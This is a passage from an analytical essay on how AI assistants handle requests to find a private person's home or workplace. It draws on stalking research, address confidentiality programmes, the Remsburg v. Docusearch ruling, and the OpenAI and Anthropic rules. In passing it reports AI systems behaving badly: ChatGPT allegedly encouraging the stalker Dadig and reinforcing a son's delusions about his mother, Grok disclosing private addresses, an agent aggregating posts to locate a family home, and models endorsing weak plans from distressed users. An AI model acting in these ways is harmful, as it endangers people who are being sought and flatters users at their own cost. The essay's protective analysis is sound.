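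The details do make the search work better. They help the assistant distinguish the right Helen Marsh from others with her name, and they suggest places and relatives to look for. An assistant that becomes less cautious when it receives them therefore treats the requester as safer than the evidence supports, just when its answer is most likely to be correct.

Some stalkers already try to get this help from people. About 28 per cent of all victims in the BJS survey said the stalker had harassed or repeatedly asked their friends or relatives for information. A sister who gets such a call can refuse, and she can warn Helen that he is looking for her. She may also know why Helen left, whereas the assistant has only his account.

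Official records would not fill that gap. Only 29 per cent of American victims reported the stalking to the police, and only 9 per cent applied for a restraining, protection or no-contact order. In England and Wales, courts issued 232 Stalking Protection Orders between February and December 2021, according to ONS, although more than a million people a year experience stalking there. An assistant therefore learns very little from finding no court order against a requester, or from his saying that no court has ever ordered him to stay away, even if that is true.

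Controlling partners also often want to know where the other person is long before a separation. In the CDC's survey, 18.6 per cent of women and 13.9 per cent of men said that a partner had at some time monitored them by demanding to know where they were and what they were doing. After a separation, such a partner may describe his search, perhaps sincerely, as worry about someone who has disappeared.

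### Stalking, separation and homicide

Research on women whose partners killed them often finds that stalking came first. In the 1990s a team led by the nursing researcher Judith McFarlane examined 141 killings and 65 attempted killings of women by current or former partners in ten American cities. The researchers interviewed the survivors and people who had known the dead women. They found that 76 per cent of the women who died and 85 per cent of the survivors had been stalked by their attacker in the year before the attack.

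Despite these percentages, partners kill very few of the women they stalk. CDC's survey implies that partners stalked about three million American women in a year, while police data suggest that partners killed about 1,700 women in 2021. Even if all of those killings followed stalking, partners would have killed well under one in a thousand of the women they stalked that year. Nonfatal violence is much more common. In an American survey from the mid-1990s, 81 per cent of women who had been stalked by a current or former husband or live-in partner said that the same man had also physically assaulted them.

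Researchers have to compare women who died with abused women who did not to find out whether stalking marks out the most dangerous abusers. Victim advocates summarise such research by saying that stalking triples the risk of homicide by a partner. The comparisons establish an association, although "triples the risk" sounds like a claim about cause. A man's determination to control a woman could lead him both to stalk her and to kill her. If so, stopping one form of stalking would not necessarily make him less dangerous.

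The evidence on separation has the same difficulty. Jacquelyn Campbell and her colleagues compared 220 women whose partners had killed them with 343 abused women in the same cities who were still alive. The risk of homicide was about nine times as high where the woman had separated from a highly controlling partner after living with him. The BJS survey found that stalking was also more common among separated people. In 2019, 3.8 per cent of them were stalked, compared with 2.5 per cent of divorced people and 0.8 per cent of married people.

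Leaving may provoke a controlling man to violence, but a woman may also leave because his violence is getting worse. In that case, the escalating violence would explain both the separation and the killing. Campbell's team adjusted for earlier threats and abuse, but for the women who had died, it had to rely on what relatives and friends knew and remembered. The finding also doesn't show that staying would have been safer, since some women who never left were killed too.

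A recent separation from a controlling partner is a sign of danger whether or not the separation caused it, so the association is useful for judging risk. An assistant's policy also depends on whether withholding an address prevents attacks, which these studies did not measure. Withholding it may not stop a man who learns the mother's address when he collects their child, or one who waits outside her office. But if a woman has moved and hidden her new address, her former partner cannot attack her at home until he finds it. That is a good reason to think disclosure matters, even without a study that measures how much.

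### Address confidentiality programmes

Most American states run an address confidentiality programme for people in this position; Washington State started the first in 1991. In a typical programme, Helen Marsh applies with the help of a trained advocate when she has moved, or is preparing to move, to a home that her former partner does not know about. If the state accepts her, she receives a substitute address, often a post office box, which she can give to state and local agencies when she renews her driving licence or enrols a child at school. The programme's office forwards her post to her real home. Many programmes also keep her real address off the public voter roll.

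In many states the office also accepts legal papers on behalf of participants, so a process server can deliver a claim against Helen without learning where she lives. Ordinary letters are a form of consent-based contact because she decides whether to reply, but a court claim can go ahead without her consent. The creditor's interest and hers conflict much less than they seem to when the only choices are giving out her address and refusing to help.

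Britain has a narrower arrangement. People who can show that their safety is at risk, for example with a court order or a statement from a senior police officer, can register to vote without their name and address appearing on the electoral register.

A substitute address protects a stalking victim only in the records that use it. Joining an address confidentiality programme does not erase earlier agency records or the copies that data brokers have already bought. Private companies often have no duty to accept the substitute address, so a delivery firm or internet provider may hold the real one. Buying a house can put her name on a public deed unless the state has extra protections for property records. Family courts sometimes order a parent to disclose an address. A relative who posts a photograph or a new employer who announces her arrival can accidentally reveal where she is.

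Aggregation makes these gaps more serious. An assistant could undo Helen's protection by combining scattered posts, as Chen and colleagues' agent did to locate a volunteer's family home. This could happen without the assistant seeing a confidential record or any agency breaking the rules.

There is little good evidence on how much safer address confidentiality programmes make their participants, partly because it is hard to count attacks that did not happen. But if a search turns up a state programme's substitute address, the person sought has told the authorities that she is in danger, and the assistant should stop looking for her home. An ordinary address does not show that someone is safe, because many people at risk have never applied or live somewhere without such a programme.

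### The Minnesota shootings

On 14 June 2025 Vance Boelter, posing as a police officer, went to the homes of Democratic politicians in Minnesota. He shot state senator John Hoffman and his wife Yvette, who both survived, and killed state representative Melissa Hortman and her husband Mark. He pleaded guilty in federal court a year later, after prosecutors said they would not seek the death penalty, according to the Associated Press' *Man pleads guilty to killing a top Minnesota Democrat and her husband* (2026). He received two life terms plus 40 years, according to WTOP News' *Man who killed Minnesota lawmaker Melissa Hortman sentenced to life* (2026).

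Notebooks that Boelter left in his car contained the names of more than 45 state and federal officials, with Hortman's home address beside her name. One listed 11 people-search services. According to The Record's *Minnesota lawmaker's alleged killer had list of data broker websites in car* (2025), he had noted which were free and how much information each needed to return detailed results. Gizmodo's *Alleged Minnesota Shooter Used Data Brokers to Find Lawmakers' Addresses* adds that he wrote that most American property records are public.

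Gizmodo's headline claims more than this evidence supports. The notebooks show that Boelter knew about the services and had compared them, but not that any of them supplied an address he used. Newstalk ZB's *Minnesota shooting targeting political figures renews calls for online privacy laws* reports that Hoffman had published his address on his legislative website, and Hortman's was reportedly on her campaign website. In the week after the shootings, the Minnesota Star Tribune said it was unclear whether Boelter had used the people-search services or public sources connected with the state. In the 1999 killing of Amy Boyer, by contrast, investigators could trace the sale of her workplace address to the man who shot her.

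Uncertainty about where Boelter found the addresses makes the case weaker evidence against people-search companies than many commentators thought. If he copied an address from a politician's own page, he could still have found it if every people-search company had been closed or an assistant had refused to open people-search profiles. Legislators have since had more reason to remove their addresses from official pages, which would directly address that source.

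The case does support two narrower conclusions. First, somebody planning several murders recorded what each service cost and required. That suggests he cared about friction, though not that a little more of it would have stopped him. Second, he was collecting names in bulk. An assistant that could find one official's address in a minute could find 45 in less than an hour. A policy that restricts only non-public addresses would allow the whole list if every address was public, although few harmless tasks require the home addresses of dozens of politicians.

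The attacks on Hortman and Hoffman also do not fit the pattern in the stalking surveys, because their attacker was not a former partner. Household surveys cannot measure well how often people plan attacks on public officials. Evidence about stalking by acquaintances should not reassure anyone about requests from strangers.

### The Dadig case

In December 2025 a federal grand jury in Pennsylvania indicted Brett Dadig, a Pittsburgh man who posted about his life on social media and in podcasts. Prosecutors alleged he had stalked and threatened more than ten women in several states. Many of the allegations concerned women who worked at or visited gyms. According to the indictment, he turned up at their workplaces, followed some of them, published details about them and kept moving to new cities after gyms banned him. Some women obtained protection orders, which he allegedly violated.

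Dadig had called ChatGPT his therapist and best friend. In the exchanges prosecutors described, the chatbot encouraged him to continue his podcast, presented the hostility it attracted as a sign that he was becoming relevant, and suggested gyms and similar places to meet the kind of wife he wanted. Some of this comes from his own accounts of the conversations, so it may not include everything he typed or the chatbot answered.

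The defendant allegedly met women in places he already went to and learned about them there. The public account of the charges includes no claim that ChatGPT found a woman's home, identified her workplace or tracked her movements, so the case does not prove that an assistant has located a stalker's victim. ChatGPT allegedly encouraged him, but that does not establish that he would have behaved differently without it, since a man who seeks approval for an obsession may find it in many places.

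A safeguard that only blocked home addresses would not have blocked anything in these exchanges. Suggesting gyms is harmless for most lonely people. It becomes dangerous when the person asking has been describing women who want him to stay away, and an assistant can notice this only if it considers the rest of the conversation. The same applies to location requests. If a man spends an hour complaining that Helen Marsh keeps blocking his calls and then politely asks where she works now, his complaints are better evidence of his purpose than the question is.

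The case also shows that an answer can be unsafe even if it doesn't include an address. Telling a stalker which gym a woman uses on Tuesday evenings may help him as much as telling him where she lives. In the BJS survey, 49 per cent of victims of traditional stalking said the stalker had shown up at, or ridden or driven past, places where the stalker had no business being, and 31 per cent said the stalker had waited for them at home, work, school or somewhere else.

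### How many requests are dangerous?

No one has published the share of location requests to AI assistants that come from dangerous people. The surveys are not enough to calculate it because they estimate how many people experience stalking, but not how many stalkers ask an assistant for help, how often they ask, or how many harmless people make similar requests.

The surveys could either overstate or understate the share of requesters who are dangerous. Someone still on good terms with a friend can ask for her new address. People turn to an assistant when they have lost contact with someone, sometimes because they frightened her into leaving. That would make dangerous people more common among requesters than in the general population. But heirs' lawyers, family historians and organisers of school reunions may each look for dozens of people, and their requests could greatly outnumber those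 from stalkers.

The companies that run assistants could review a random sample of conversations, under strict privacy controls, to estimate how many include a request to locate a private individual. They could also record what the requester already knew and whether the assistant gave a location. They should count requests as well as requesters, because one obsessed person might ask a hundred times. Reviewers could also mark conversations that contain threats or mention a protection order, but this would identify only openly alarming requests and miss careful stalkers, whose requests would look like those of old friends.

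Finding the hidden cases requires evidence from outside the conversation. Police and prosecutors could record whether a stalker used an assistant, what he asked and whether the answer led him to the victim. Their files would still miss most cases if victims report stalking as rarely as they did in 2019. Victim surveys reach people who never went to the police, but many victims do not know how the stalker found them.

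Researchers could also run a trial of consent-based contact, in which trained intermediaries approach a random sample of the people whom requesters had asked to find. Without revealing these people's whereabouts, the intermediaries would ask them whether they would welcome the contact and whether they feared the requester. Some would refuse to answer, and those in deepest hiding would be the hardest to reach. Many who did not want contact would have reasons other than fear. The trial would need careful safeguards, because a message saying that someone is looking for her could terrify a woman in hiding. But researchers could compare the requester's account with that of the person sought, which they cannot do from conversation logs.

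Until such data exist, anyone who estimates the harm from answering or refusing has to assume what share of requests are dangerous. The easiest improvement would be to add a question to the next national survey. BJS already asks whether the stalker pestered friends and relatives for information, and it could also ask there whether the stalker used a people-search site or an AI assistant.

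## Rules that already apply to assistants and platforms

AI companies have had to write rules for location requests without knowing how many requests come from dangerous people. Most publish a usage policy, which tells customers what they may do with the product. OpenAI and Anthropic also publish documents on how their models should respond. These documents matter more for location requests, because a usage policy is unlikely to stop a man who is looking for his former partner and has never read it.

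### OpenAI's rule and its examples

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, sets rules for its models in a document called the Model Spec. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) requires them to withhold people's private or sensitive details, including any that the user could find on the web. An address, for example, isn't exempt just because it is public. The rule has the document's highest level of authority, so neither users nor the developers who build products on the models can switch it off. The models still have to work out what counts as private, which OpenAI says depends partly on context. For public figures, they should provide information that is generally public and unlikely to cause harm.

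In the first example, a user in Toronto asks for the mayor's phone number and email address. The model should give her office contact details, and OpenAI counts a refusal as a mistake. The user then says he meant her personal mobile number. The model should decline, because people expect such numbers to stay private, and offer to help him reach her through official channels.

For the same reason, the model should list estate agents in Plano, Texas, with their contact details. They hold no public office, but they advertise their numbers because they want calls from strangers.

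Another user wants to propose a business partnership to a company called Acme and asks for every employee's email address, home address, phone number, social security number and credit card details. OpenAI wants the model to withhold the private details and suggest a better way to approach the company. It rejects both a flat refusal and an answer in which the model collects names from LinkedIn, guesses email addresses, sends test messages to see which bounce, and looks up the employees' homes on Chicago's property map. The second rejected answer fairly describes aggregation, and much of it relies on public sources.

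In the last example, a user uploads an alumni directory and asks for a table of names, class years and phone numbers. The model should produce the table. OpenAI reasons that reformatting the information adds little risk because the user already has it, and that ordinary software could do the same job. The model should assume that the user has the right to share the file. But it may use only what the user has supplied, so it may not fetch restricted material from a link or a title, or fill in what is missing.

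The Acme and alumni examples can both end with a list of private individuals' phone numbers, but they differ in who found the numbers. That distinction is sensible because the assistant's search makes people easier to find. Still, OpenAI's claim that reformatting adds little risk is too general. For example, a man with a directory of 4,000 graduates could ask for only the women from one year who live in one town, and the assistant would give him a shortlist without adding any facts.

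The mayor has an office number and a personal one, but a self-employed person may have only one number and one address. Suppose Helen Marsh flees to another city and teaches piano in her living room, so her business listing gives her home address. The estate agent example suggests that the assistant should pass it on, but the rule about private information suggests that it shouldn't.

Under a separate Model Spec rule on illicit behaviour, the model should assume the best if a user's intent is unclear and no other rule forbids an answer, and it should never ask about intent in order to decide whether to refuse. In the mayor example, the model may still invite the user to say why he wants to contact her, because his reason affects only which official channel the model suggests. It won't give him her private number whatever his reason, and OpenAI says explicitly that its restrictions on such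 content have no exception for a good cause.

Giving a reason therefore doesn't help the requester, whether it is a liar's invented story or a process server's true one. The number of false refusals this causes depends on how broadly the model interprets "private". The examples give little help with that, because none of them involves someone looking for one named private individual, which is what most of the requesters described so far want.

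### The October 2026 version

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list smaller updates to the Model Spec in December 2025 and August 2026, and neither entry mentions the privacy rule. A larger revision followed on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a document organised around five values, the first being faithfulness to human intent. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most rules remain defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits where people need protection. Anyone relying on an older example should check that it is still in the Model Spec.

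Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new version with an older one and found them similar in philosophy and practice. He noticed that OpenAI's explanation of the purpose of its highest-level rules now puts more emphasis on exposing private personal information and less on physical harm, which he thinks is a mistake. The change may matter little for location requests, because giving a stalker an address exposes private information and can lead to physical harm. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so are little help with difficult cases. The Acme example has the same problem, since hardly anyone thinks an assistant should hand out credit card numbers.

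Under a new note, the model should not get around a restriction by delegating or acting indirectly. This could help with agents like the one Chen and colleagues built, although a model that is given only one small task may not detect that it is part of a restricted one.

The new version also adopts the language of contextual integrity. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes OpenAI's example of a woman who tells the model that she is pregnant and later asks it to draft a message to her colleagues. The draft must not reveal the pregnancy. This protects the user's own information from being leaked, whereas in a location request the user is asking for somebody else's. The guidance on memory is more relevant. OpenAI tells the model to weigh the benefit of using earlier conversations against risks such as misreading them. If a man complained last week that Helen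 Marsh had blocked his number and asks for her address today, the model would have good reason to use the earlier conversation.

OpenAI admits that its models do not fully follow the Model Spec. In its own tests, overall compliance ranged from 72 to 89 per cent across models up to GPT-5.4 Thinking.

### Anthropic's policies and constitution

Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, forbids customers to use its products to track a person's physical location without consent or to gather non-public contact details without permission. These rules are in the version of its usage policy that took effect in September 2025. A help page applies the policy to agents and lists tracking, profiling and facial recognition among the concerns.

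These bans clearly cover a man who asks an agent to check every morning where his former wife has been. They fit a single question about Helen Marsh's address less well, because "tracking" suggests repeated monitoring and an address on a people-search site is arguably not a non-public detail. OpenAI's rule does cover that question, because it includes information that is already online.

Claude's constitution, which Anthropic published in January 2026, describes the character and judgement that the company wants the model to have. Its short list of things Claude must never do, such as helping to make biological weapons, does not include finding a private individual. Under the constitution, Claude should instead weigh privacy and freedom from undue surveillance along with other values, including access to information, people's welfare and their autonomy. Claude should also consider how likely,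 severe and reversible a harm is, and how much its help adds to what is freely available.

Anthropic suggests that when a message's purpose is unclear, Claude imagine everyone who might plausibly send it and ask which response would be best across all of them. Some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should decline even if only one requester in a thousand, or in a million, would misuse them. Other tasks are fine even if most requesters mean harm, because those requesters could do little damage with the help. The threshold B/(B + H) for answering everyone follows from the same reasoning.

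Imagining everyone who might send a given message works better than guessing whether one requester is lying. It also shows why extra context can change the answer, since fewer kinds of people would plausibly send the longer message. But Claude has to guess how many of each kind there are, so two versions of the model could reach different answers. The imagined group also includes only requesters, so Claude has to remember separately that the person sought will bear most of the harm.

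### xAI, Google and Meta

The other large developers' published rules are shorter. xAI, which makes Grok, forbids users from violating a person's privacy. Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI, as revised in December 2024, bars tracking or monitoring people without their consent. Meta's policy for its Llama models bars users from collecting, disclosing or inferring private or sensitive information about individuals unless they have a legal right to do so. Meta's wording is the most useful for aggregation because it covers inferred information that appears on no web page.

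All three policies address the user and don't specify how the assistant should answer. When Grok gave Futurism's reporters the home addresses of private individuals, outsiders could call the result dangerous but could not point to a sentence in xAI's usage policy that required Grok to respond differently.

### Fixed rules or judgement

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues for writing rules down. A model sees only the current interaction and rarely knows the user's situation or intent, or what will happen to the answer. Greater intelligence would not supply those facts or settle how to trade one person's privacy against another's wish to make contact, which is a question of values. A written rule makes similar requests more likely to get similar answers and gives the public something definite to criticise. If ChatGPT discloses a private address, anyone can compare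 the answer with the rule and call it an error, whereas if Claude does, they have to argue about whether it weighed the considerations well.

Anthropic generally prefers judgement to rules because rules cannot anticipate every situation and can produce bad results when a model follows them rigidly. For example, a rule against disclosing addresses might stop an assistant from telling a solicitor where to send an heir's money. Anthropic also worries that a model taught to follow a rule even when it doesn't serve the user might learn to put protecting itself above helping people, and then behave that way in other situations.

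But Anthropic accepts that firm rules work better when mistakes could do severe harm, when a model's judgement may not be reliable enough, or when people would be encouraged to manipulate a model that had no firm commitment. Requests for a private individual's home address seem to meet all three conditions. A wrong decision can be fatal, the assistant cannot check the requester's story, and more people will invent stories if they know the model accepts convincing ones.

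OpenAI and Anthropic also differ less than this contrast suggests, because OpenAI's rule requires judgement about what is private and Anthropic's usage policy adds fixed bans. The case for a fixed rule looks strongest for finding a private individual's home and disclosing it to someone who has offered only an explanation of why they want it. It looks much weaker for anything else the assistant might do for that person, such as suggesting how to send a letter or ask a court for help.

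### What platforms forbid people to post

Social media companies have dealt with home addresses for longer than AI companies have. In 2021 Meta asked its Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews its content decisions, for advice on private residential addresses. At the time, Meta banned users from posting them but made an exception for addresses that were already publicly available, including those in public records or in reports by at least five news outlets.

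In February 2022 the board recommended ending that exception. It acknowledged that addresses can be useful in journalism and civic activism, but considered the harm from doxxing serious and hard to remedy. It also wanted Meta to allow pictures of a home's exterior when the property is the focus of a news story, unless someone posts them to organise a protest against the resident. In April, Meta agreed to drop the exception and to let users share the addresses of senior officials' official residences.

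Other companies' rules have similar limits.

| Service | What the rule covers | Information that is already public | Notable exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram | Posting a private home address | Still covered, after the board's advice | Official residences of senior officials |
| X | Posting a home address or someone's live location without permission | X may still remove a home address | Locations posted after a delay |
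| Reddit | Posting personal information or linking to it | Still covered | Professional contact details of public figures |
| Google Search | Search results that show a person's address, phone number or email address, if the person asks for removal | The policy exists for such pages | Government records and pages of wider value, such as news |

X added the rule on live locations in December 2022, after a dispute about an account that followed Elon Musk's private jet. The exception for delayed posts makes sense for a traveller, who will have left by the time anyone reads the post, but a delay gives much less protection to someone who visits the same gym every Tuesday. Reddit's exception resembles OpenAI's mayor example, since it allows links for contacting a member of Congress or a chief executive at work.

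These rules fit an assistant's private answers imperfectly. A post may reach thousands of strangers, any of whom could be dangerous, but an answer reaches one person, so a ban that suits Facebook would be too strict in many private conversations. For example, it is fine for one cousin to give another their aunt's address, though neither should post it. However, the person asking an assistant is looking for that particular individual, and most readers of a post are not.

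Platforms can also correct some of their mistakes. The victim or a friend may see a post and report it, and moderators can take it down. They can read the caption and replies too, which often show whether the author wants to expose someone to harassment. An assistant has to get the decision right before it answers, because the person sought never sees the answer and so cannot report it, and the requester still knows the address after the conversation is deleted.

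Google's removal policy is a closer comparison because a search engine, like an assistant, answers one person at a time. Since April 2022, people have been able to ask Google to remove results that show their contact details, even if nobody has threatened them. Google sometimes hides a page only from searches that include the person's name, and the page itself stays online either way. An assistant that uses another search index, or opens a people-search site directly, could retrieve the person's address with no indication that they had asked Google to hide it.

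### Amy Boyer and the duty of care

Companies choose their own platform rules, but the law can also impose duties. The closest U.S. case to a location request is *Remsburg v. Docusearch*, which the New Hampshire Supreme Court decided in 2003.

In July 1999 Liam Youens, who had been obsessed with Amy Boyer since they were at school, contacted Docusearch, a company that sold personal information through its website. He gave his name, address and telephone number and paid $20 by credit card for her date of birth. Docusearch sent him the birth dates of several women called Amy Boyer, but none was hers. He asked whether her home address would help and supplied it. He then paid another $45 for her Social Security number, which Docusearch had obtained from a credit reporting agency.

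Youens then paid $109 to learn where she worked. When that search failed, he ordered it again. A subcontractor called Boyer, lied about who she was and her reason for calling, and got Boyer to name her employer. Docusearch passed the workplace address to Youens on 8 September. On 15 October he drove there, shot Boyer dead as she left work, and killed himself. Police found his website, where he had written about stalking and killing her.

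Boyer's mother, Helen Remsburg, sued Docusearch in federal court, which asked the New Hampshire Supreme Court what state law required. Under state law, people are not normally responsible for someone else's crime, but the Supreme Court recognised an exception where a person's own conduct creates a special opportunity for crime. It reasoned that stalking and identity theft are foreseeable results of selling personal information. Private investigators and information brokers therefore have a duty to take reasonable care when they disclose a third person's information to a client. The court thought this especially true when they know neither the client nor the client's purpose.

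The court considered privacy separately and held that Boyer's estate could not sue for intrusion over her workplace address, because anyone could have watched her go to work. A claim over her social security number was possible. The court also held that someone deceived by a call like the subcontractor's could sue under the state's consumer protection law. So a company can still have to take care when it sells a fact that is open to public view. Youens already had Boyer's home address. He used her workplace address to find and kill her, and a safeguard that covered only home addresses would not have blocked its release.

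The ruling requires reasonable care in selling addresses but does not ban the sales, and the court did not list the checks that would count as reasonable care. The court also did not decide whether Docusearch had been careless or whether carelessness had caused Boyer's death. No jury decided those questions either, because the parties settled in 2004. Courts in other states may find the reasoning persuasive but do not have to follow it.

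Some American statutes impose more specific duties. The Driver's Privacy Protection Act of 1994 permits the release of addresses from motor vehicle records only for listed purposes. Congress passed it after an obsessed fan murdered the actress Rebecca Schaeffer, whose address a private investigator had obtained from such records. New Jersey's Daniel's Law lets judges, prosecutors and police officers demand that a company stop disclosing their home addresses. The state passed it after a gunman killed a federal judge's son at the family's home in 2020. Neither law would cover most private individuals whose addresses appear on people-search sites.

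No court or regulator is publicly known to have applied a duty like the one in *Remsburg* to an AI company for telling a user where someone lives or works. A lawsuit filed in December 2025 seeks to hold OpenAI responsible for harm to someone who was not its user. The estate of Suzanne Adams, a Connecticut woman whose son killed her, alleged that ChatGPT had reinforced his delusions about her. Adams and her son lived together, so the case does not involve helping a user find someone.

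An AI company could argue that it differs from Docusearch, which charged a separate fee for each fact and arranged the deceptive call. It might also invoke Section 230, a federal law that generally protects online services from liability for information that others provide. Courts have not settled whether that protection covers text that an assistant composes from other people's pages. A victim's lawyer could reply that the assistant, like Docusearch, took a name from a stranger, searched until it found the right woman and gave the stranger the result. The lawyer could add that the assistant was able to read the whole conversation, which may reveal more about the requester than a credit card order does.

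OpenAI's 2025 instruction never to ask about intent when deciding whether to refuse would be awkward in such a case, because the New Hampshire court was most concerned about brokers who did not know why their clients wanted the information. A company with that instruction would have to show that it took care in another way, such as withholding private addresses from everyone.

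## Reading the request

An assistant often knows more about a requester than Docusearch knew about Liam Youens, because people explain themselves to it. The assistant should first work out whom the requester wants to find, then how precise a location they want, and only then what the conversation shows about their purpose and their relationship to that person. This order helps because requesters can easily lie about their purpose but have to be fairly truthful about whom they want to find and what they want to know. Sometimes the purpose doesn't matter, as when someone asks for the telephone number of a dental surgery.

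### Whom the requester wants to find

An assistant can usually give out the work contact details of public figures and professionals, but not their private ones, as in OpenAI's examples of a mayor and an estate agent. Most other adults are private individuals. If the assistant can't tell whether a name belongs to a private individual, it should assume that it does, because mistaking a private individual for a public figure can send a stranger to their home, while mistaking a senator for a private individual delays a letter to her office.

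Requesters often don't mention that the person they want to find is a child. "My daughter" could be eight or thirty-eight, so the assistant should find out her age before it searches. Someone who knows a child's school or football team knows where to find the child, as with an adult's workplace, and can use the timetable to work out when. An adult with a right to know where a child is can normally ask the school, the other parent, a court or the police, although separated parents in a dispute may find that harder.

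Anyone may be in hiding, including dentists and senators. The clearest sign is a substitute address from a state programme. Other signs are a recent change of name, several accounts closed in the same month, or a requester's remark that the person "dropped off the face of the earth". Each of these has innocent explanations, since people change their names when they marry and many older people never had an online account. But if several appear together, even a work number may be unsafe to give out, because it can reveal where the person can be found on weekdays.

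Some requesters supply a username, a photograph or a car's number plate instead of a name and ask who the person is. The assistant can't classify the person as public or private until it has identified them, and by then it has already done much of what a dangerous requester would want. It should therefore treat an unidentified person as a private individual from the start.

### How precise a location the requester wants

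Location requests range from a question about whether someone is still alive to a question about where they are at this moment.

| Detail | Use to a harmless requester | Use to a dangerous requester |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the person is alive | Relief, or news of a death | Confirmation that there is someone to look for |
| A professional contact, such as an office email address | A way to send a message | A way to harass, but not always a place to go |
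| City | Knowing how far away they live, or which court to use | A much smaller area to search |
| Workplace | Somewhere to write or call | A place to wait, with predictable hours |
| Home address | Somewhere to send a card or serve court papers | A place to find the person alone |
| Present whereabouts, including routines | Very little, except in an emergency | A time and place for an attack |

The danger usually increases down the table, but not for everyone. Amy Boyer's killer used her workplace address to find her. If the person is the only vet in a small town, naming the town is almost the same as naming the surgery. Even proof that someone is alive can reveal too much if it is a link to last month's local newspaper.

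A requester can also move down the table one message at a time. Suppose he asks whether Helen Marsh is alive, then which city she lives in, then which of the city's music schools has a piano teacher called Helen. He never asks directly where she works, but he can learn it from the answers. The assistant should judge each answer together with what it has already disclosed.

The requester's stated purpose determines how much detail he needs. If he says he wants to reconnect with an old friend, but turns down every offer of help with a message and insists on her street address, he is asking for more than his purpose requires. He may only want to send flowers, but the mismatch is worth noticing because a dangerous requester would have to give up on getting the address to avoid it.

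### Which signals separate dangerous requesters from harmless ones

A signal is anything in the conversation that suggests danger is more or less likely. A signal is useful if it appears much more often with dangerous requesters than with harmless ones, or the reverse, and is hard to fake or hide. Nobody has measured these properties for location requests, so the ratings below are judgements.

| Signal | How well it separates requesters | How easily a requester can fake or hide it |
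|---|---|---|
| The person has blocked the requester or refused contact | Well | Easy to leave out |
| A court has ordered the requester to stay away | Very well | Easy to leave out |
| The person recently moved to get away from the requester | Very well | Easy to describe as a disappearance |
| The requester doesn't want the person to know | Fairly well, though process servers and people planning surprises may want the same | Easy to leave out |
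| The requester asks about routines | Well | Hard to hide, because he has to ask in order to find out |
| The requester asks about relatives | Fairly well, though family historians ask too | Hard to hide, for the same reason |
| The requester accepts help with a message instead of an address | Fairly well | Costly to fake |
| The requester knows the person's history | Barely | A former partner has no need to fake it |
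| The requester states a kind purpose | Barely | Free to fake |

Warning signs in a request are seldom fake, since hardly anyone would invent a court order against themselves to obtain an address. They are often missing, though, because the requester has left them out. Requesters have more reason to fake reassuring signs. A stalker can easily type "I just want to apologise", and may even mean it.

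Requesters who reveal a warning sign often explain it away in the same sentence. A man may write that Helen's family has turned her against him, or that her phone must be broken because his calls no longer go through. The assistant should separate what happened from his explanation. In both cases she has stopped answering him, and he doesn't know why or doesn't want to say.

As in the Dadig case, a warning can come from tasks unrelated to finding anyone. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026) describes a lawsuit that a woman filed against OpenAI in April 2026. She alleged that her former boyfriend used GPT-4o to write clinical-style reports portraying her as abusive and dangerous, then sent them to her family, friends, colleagues and clients. Four days later, a California judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account suspended until a hearing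 in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). These are allegations, but reports like those would be a strong warning if the man who requested them later asked where she worked.

### How much a warning sign should change the estimate

A calculation with assumed numbers can show how far an assistant should rely on these signals. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 location requests come from dangerous people, and that a warning sign, such as a mention of blocked calls, appears in 30 per cent of dangerous requests and 1 per cent of harmless ones.

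The sign then appears in 30 dangerous requests and 99 harmless ones, so a request with the sign has a 30 in 129 chance of being dangerous, or about 23 per cent. Of the 9,871 requests without the sign, 70 are dangerous, or 0.7 per cent. Before reading the conversation, the assistant would have put the chance at 1 per cent. Finding the sign raises that estimate more than twentyfold, but not finding it lowers the estimate by less than a third, because most of the dangerous requesters in the example never show it.

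The absence of a warning sign therefore doesn't justify disclosing an address, though its presence can justify caution. If a harmful disclosure is 999 times as bad as a false refusal, the assistant should answer only when the chance of harm is below 0.1 per cent, as before. For requests without the sign, the chance is still seven times that threshold.

The result depends on the assumed share of dangerous requests, so it is worth varying.

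| Assumed share of requests that are dangerous | Chance of danger with the sign | Chance of danger without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.07% |
| 1% | 23% | 0.7% |
| 5% | 61% | 3.6% |
| 10% | 77% | 7.3% |

If a request contains the warning sign, the chance that the requester is dangerous ranges from about 3 per cent to 77 per cent, depending on how common dangerous requesters are. A missing sign lowers the risk by slightly less than a third in every row. With the 0.1 per cent threshold, it would change the decision only if the starting share of dangerous requesters were between 0.1 and about 0.14 per cent. Nobody knows that share nearly precisely enough for a policy to rely on a missing sign.

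Signals are more useful when the requester wants something less precise. If wrongly giving out an office email address is only nine times as bad as wrongly withholding it, the threshold for withholding rises to 10 per cent. At a starting share of 1 per cent, the assistant should then give the email address if it finds no warning sign and withhold it if it finds one. It should withhold a home address in both cases.

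In the example, 99 of the 129 requesters who show the sign are harmless, which is a reason not to tell someone he sounds like a stalker. The sign is still just as useful for deciding what to disclose.

The absence of the sign would be more reassuring if nearly every dangerous requester showed it. If 95 per cent did, the chance of danger without it would fall to 0.05 per cent. But requesters control what they mention, and they will mention less once they learn what the assistant looks for. If only 10 per cent of dangerous requesters showed the sign, the chance of danger would be 9 per cent with it and 0.9 per cent without it, the latter only slightly below the starting estimate.

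Several signs together are stronger evidence than one, but the assistant can't simply multiply their effects. A man who mentions a court order is also likely to mention that the woman he is looking for blocked him, so the second fact adds less than it would by itself.

### Signals that mislead

Distress is common among people with good reasons to search. A woman whose brother has been missing for a week is likely to be frantic, but so is a controlling man whose wife has left him. Yet emotion affects how models answer. *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement* (2026) describes a test in which six commercial models responded to people with a weak case for a big decision, such as living on savings and a side income of about $75 a month to write full time. Adding expressions of burnout and desperation, without changing the facts, made five of the six models more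 likely to endorse the decision. If this also happens with location requests, a model could give a desperate requester an address that it would not give a calm one.

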